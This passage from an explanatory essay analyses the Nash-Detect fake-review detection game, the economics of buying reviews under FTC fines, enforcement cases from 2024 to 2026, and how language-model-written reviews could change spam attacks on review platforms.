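Dou and colleagues trained Nash-Detect for 50 episodes. The spammer's probability of using new accounts fell, and the platform gave high weights to Fraudar and GANG and a low weight to fBox. For the final test, they gave the spammer different accounts but kept the same targets, and repeated the attack ten times. On YelpChi and YelpNYC, the attacks had a lower average practical effect against Nash-Detect than against any single detector or an equal weighting of all five. On YelpZip, Fraudar alone did better. More of the test accounts there had over 100 reviews, and these formed large dense blocks that Fraudar could easily find. Dou and colleagues conclude that a platform should train on a varied set of accounts and products.

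They also varied the attack during training. The spammer spread its reviews over five or fifteen days and mixed in four-star ratings, or gave one star to damage a competitor. Each time, the practical effect stayed below the worst case, which is the largest effect any single attack had against any single detector. That standard is easy to meet, because the worst case on YelpChi is 4.913 and using Fraudar alone would keep the effect at or below 4.896.

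### Whether the result is an equilibrium

Dou and colleagues say that their algorithm finds one Nash equilibrium, that others may exist, and that uniqueness is hard to prove except in very restrictive settings. Having several equilibria matters as little here as it did for the bank, because the game is zero-sum. It is less clear that the algorithm has reached an equilibrium, or that one exists.

The usual theorems do not guarantee an equilibrium here, because the platform plays a pure strategy and its ranking can change abruptly with the weights. Dou and colleagues call the weights a mixed strategy, but the platform uses them to add up five scores into one fixed ranking. An equilibrium would certainly exist if the platform, like the spammer, drew its strategy at random from a finite list.

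Drawing one detector at random, as a bank does with its rules, would not have helped on YelpChi. A platform that always uses Fraudar limits the spammer to 4.896, and a spammer who picks elite accounts at random gets at least that much against every detector. These two strategies are therefore an equilibrium of the game in the table, with no mixing on either side. Any gain Nash-Detect makes over Fraudar must come from combining the detectors' scores, which can rank a review near the top when several detectors score it as mildly suspicious.

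The training rules also differ from the game. The platform minimises a smooth substitute for the practical effect, while the spammer's reward depends on how a target did compared with the others. That reward is always positive, so a clearly worse strategy keeps some probability, whereas in an exact equilibrium it would have none. The probabilities of the four elite strategies kept fluctuating during training. This need not be a fault, because the four achieve nearly the same effect against most detectors, which gives the spammer little reason to prefer one. But neither smooth detector weights nor a falling loss proves that the players reached equilibrium.

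A direct test would hold the learned weights fixed and train a new spammer against them. If the new spammer did much better than the old one, the weights would not be an equilibrium strategy. The same test with the roles reversed would check the spammer's strategy. Dou and colleagues ran neither test. Their test spammer picked each of the five strategies equally often, so about a fifth of its attacks came from the new accounts that it had learned to avoid. The results show that the learned weights work well against that mixture on two of the three collections.

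Other simplifications probably matter as much. The five detectors never change, so Nash-Detect cannot learn a signal that all of them miss. The spammer chooses its strategy for each target separately, although a real one could plan a whole campaign across products. The researchers gave the spammer the accounts that Prior scored as least suspicious, which puts Prior at a disadvantage from the start. A platform could use the double-oracle method to add attacks to the list, but it would still need a way to search for strong new ones.

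### How a fine changes the attack

Fake reviews cost the spammer nothing in Nash-Detect. A real seller has to pay for them and may also be fined. If a seller buys $n$ reviews, its cost is

$$\theta_a(n)=n\,(c+\pi F)-m\,\Delta R(n),$$

where $c$ is the price of a review, $\pi$ is the chance of a fine for each one, $F$ is the fine, $\Delta R(n)$ is the extra revenue and $m$ is the share of it that the seller keeps as profit. The expected fine $\pi F$ works like a higher price.

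Suppose the restaurant with 100 reviews has a baseline revenue of $500,000 and keeps 20% of any additional revenue as profit. If a review from an elite account costs $110 and the platform removes nothing, the restaurant buys 15, since the fifteenth brings in $111 of profit and a sixteenth would bring in $104. An expected fine of $140 per review raises the cost to $250, and the restaurant buys only seven. The number of fake reviews falls by more than half, but their effect on revenue falls only from 4.7% to 3.5%, because the first few elite reviews account for most of the effect. The fine would stop a seller who relied on new accounts from buying any reviews, because even the first would bring in only $52.

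The United States has had a fine of roughly this kind since 2024. That August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a rule against creating, selling or buying fake reviews. The rule explicitly covers AI-generated reviews attributed to people who do not exist, and it bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It lets the FTC seek civil penalties from those who knowingly violate it. The agency argued that case-by-case enforcement without such penalties might not deter them. Star ratings without text count as reviews too, according to Goodwin's *FTC Publishes New Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, as Revision Legal's *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews* reports. If each fake review counted as a violation, a one-in-380 chance of the maximum would give the expected fine of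 $140.

### Enforcement since 2024

The chance of a penalty was low at first. By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in one case, against a company called Growth Cave, and had sent warning letters to ten other companies, according to DLA Piper (2025). In 2026 it used the rule against at least three more:

- **TruHeight**, which sold supplements said to make children taller. The FTC alleged in April that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website.
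- **Premium Home Service**, which allegedly invented thousands of local repair companies. The FTC said it used made-up five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star ones. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* dates the complaint to 11 May.
- **Digital Forensics**, which sold help to victims of sextortion. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes the October complaint, which alleges that the company paid people to write reviews. Some were rideshare drivers, who photographed its paperwork in different places to suggest that it had done work there.

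The FTC says TruHeight's final order sets a judgment of $4 million, but the company and its owners have to pay only $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest. Even if the whole $750,000 were for the reviews, that would be at most a few hundred dollars per review.

In all four cases, the agency also accused the company of deceiving customers in other ways. A restaurant that serves decent food and buys 15 reviews probably runs a much smaller risk. Violations can also be hard to prove. In a separate October 2026 case, the FTC alleged that many reviews of the company GovAssist were fabricated but did not accuse it of breaking the rule. Legal 500 notes that the rule's provisions on fake reviews apply only to those who write, create, buy or sell them, and that the complaint does not identify who did. A seller who hides its purchases well therefore lowers $\pi$ as well as the risk of removal.

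Platforms and regulators also catch different things. TruHeight's employees posted on the company's own website, where no independent platform was looking for fake reviews.

### Reviews written by language models

People can no longer recognise a fake review by reading it. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), which reports three studies, people trying to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models did no better, and some did worse. People were too sceptical of positive reviews and were especially likely to misjudge fake negative ones, which would help a seller who wants to damage a competitor. Nash-Detect can be trained against such attacks, but the platform has to know whether a spammer is promoting a product or attacking it, or else run two detectors. Dou and colleagues left that problem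 for later work.

These results concern how people and general-purpose language models judge authenticity, so they do not rule out detection from an account's history or its links to products. None of the five strategies in Nash-Detect depends on the wording of a review, so better machine-written text alone would not have changed Nash-Detect's results.

Cheaper text can still change the attack by making large numbers of reviews affordable. Suppose the restaurant has $1,650 to spend and, as before, the platform removes nothing. The restaurant can buy 15 reviews from elite accounts at $110 each, which raise revenue by 4.7%, or 165 reviews from new accounts at $10 each, which raise it by 3.3%. If language models cut the price of a review from a new account to $2, the restaurant can buy 825 of them, which raise revenue by 4.7%, as much as the elite reviews do. Nash-Detect cannot represent this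 effect because every strategy posts 15 reviews per target regardless of price, which is partly why its spammer learns to avoid new accounts.

A restaurant that suddenly gains 825 reviews is easy to notice, so a platform can give more weight to timing and account age. Elite accounts may be a harder problem, because a language model can write plausible reviews of dozens of places that nobody involved has visited, which could help an account earn elite status. Dou and colleagues give the spammer a fixed set of elite accounts. If spammers can instead create them cheaply, the price of elite accounts will fall too, and a platform that wants elite status to remain a useful signal would have to base it on something other than written reviews.
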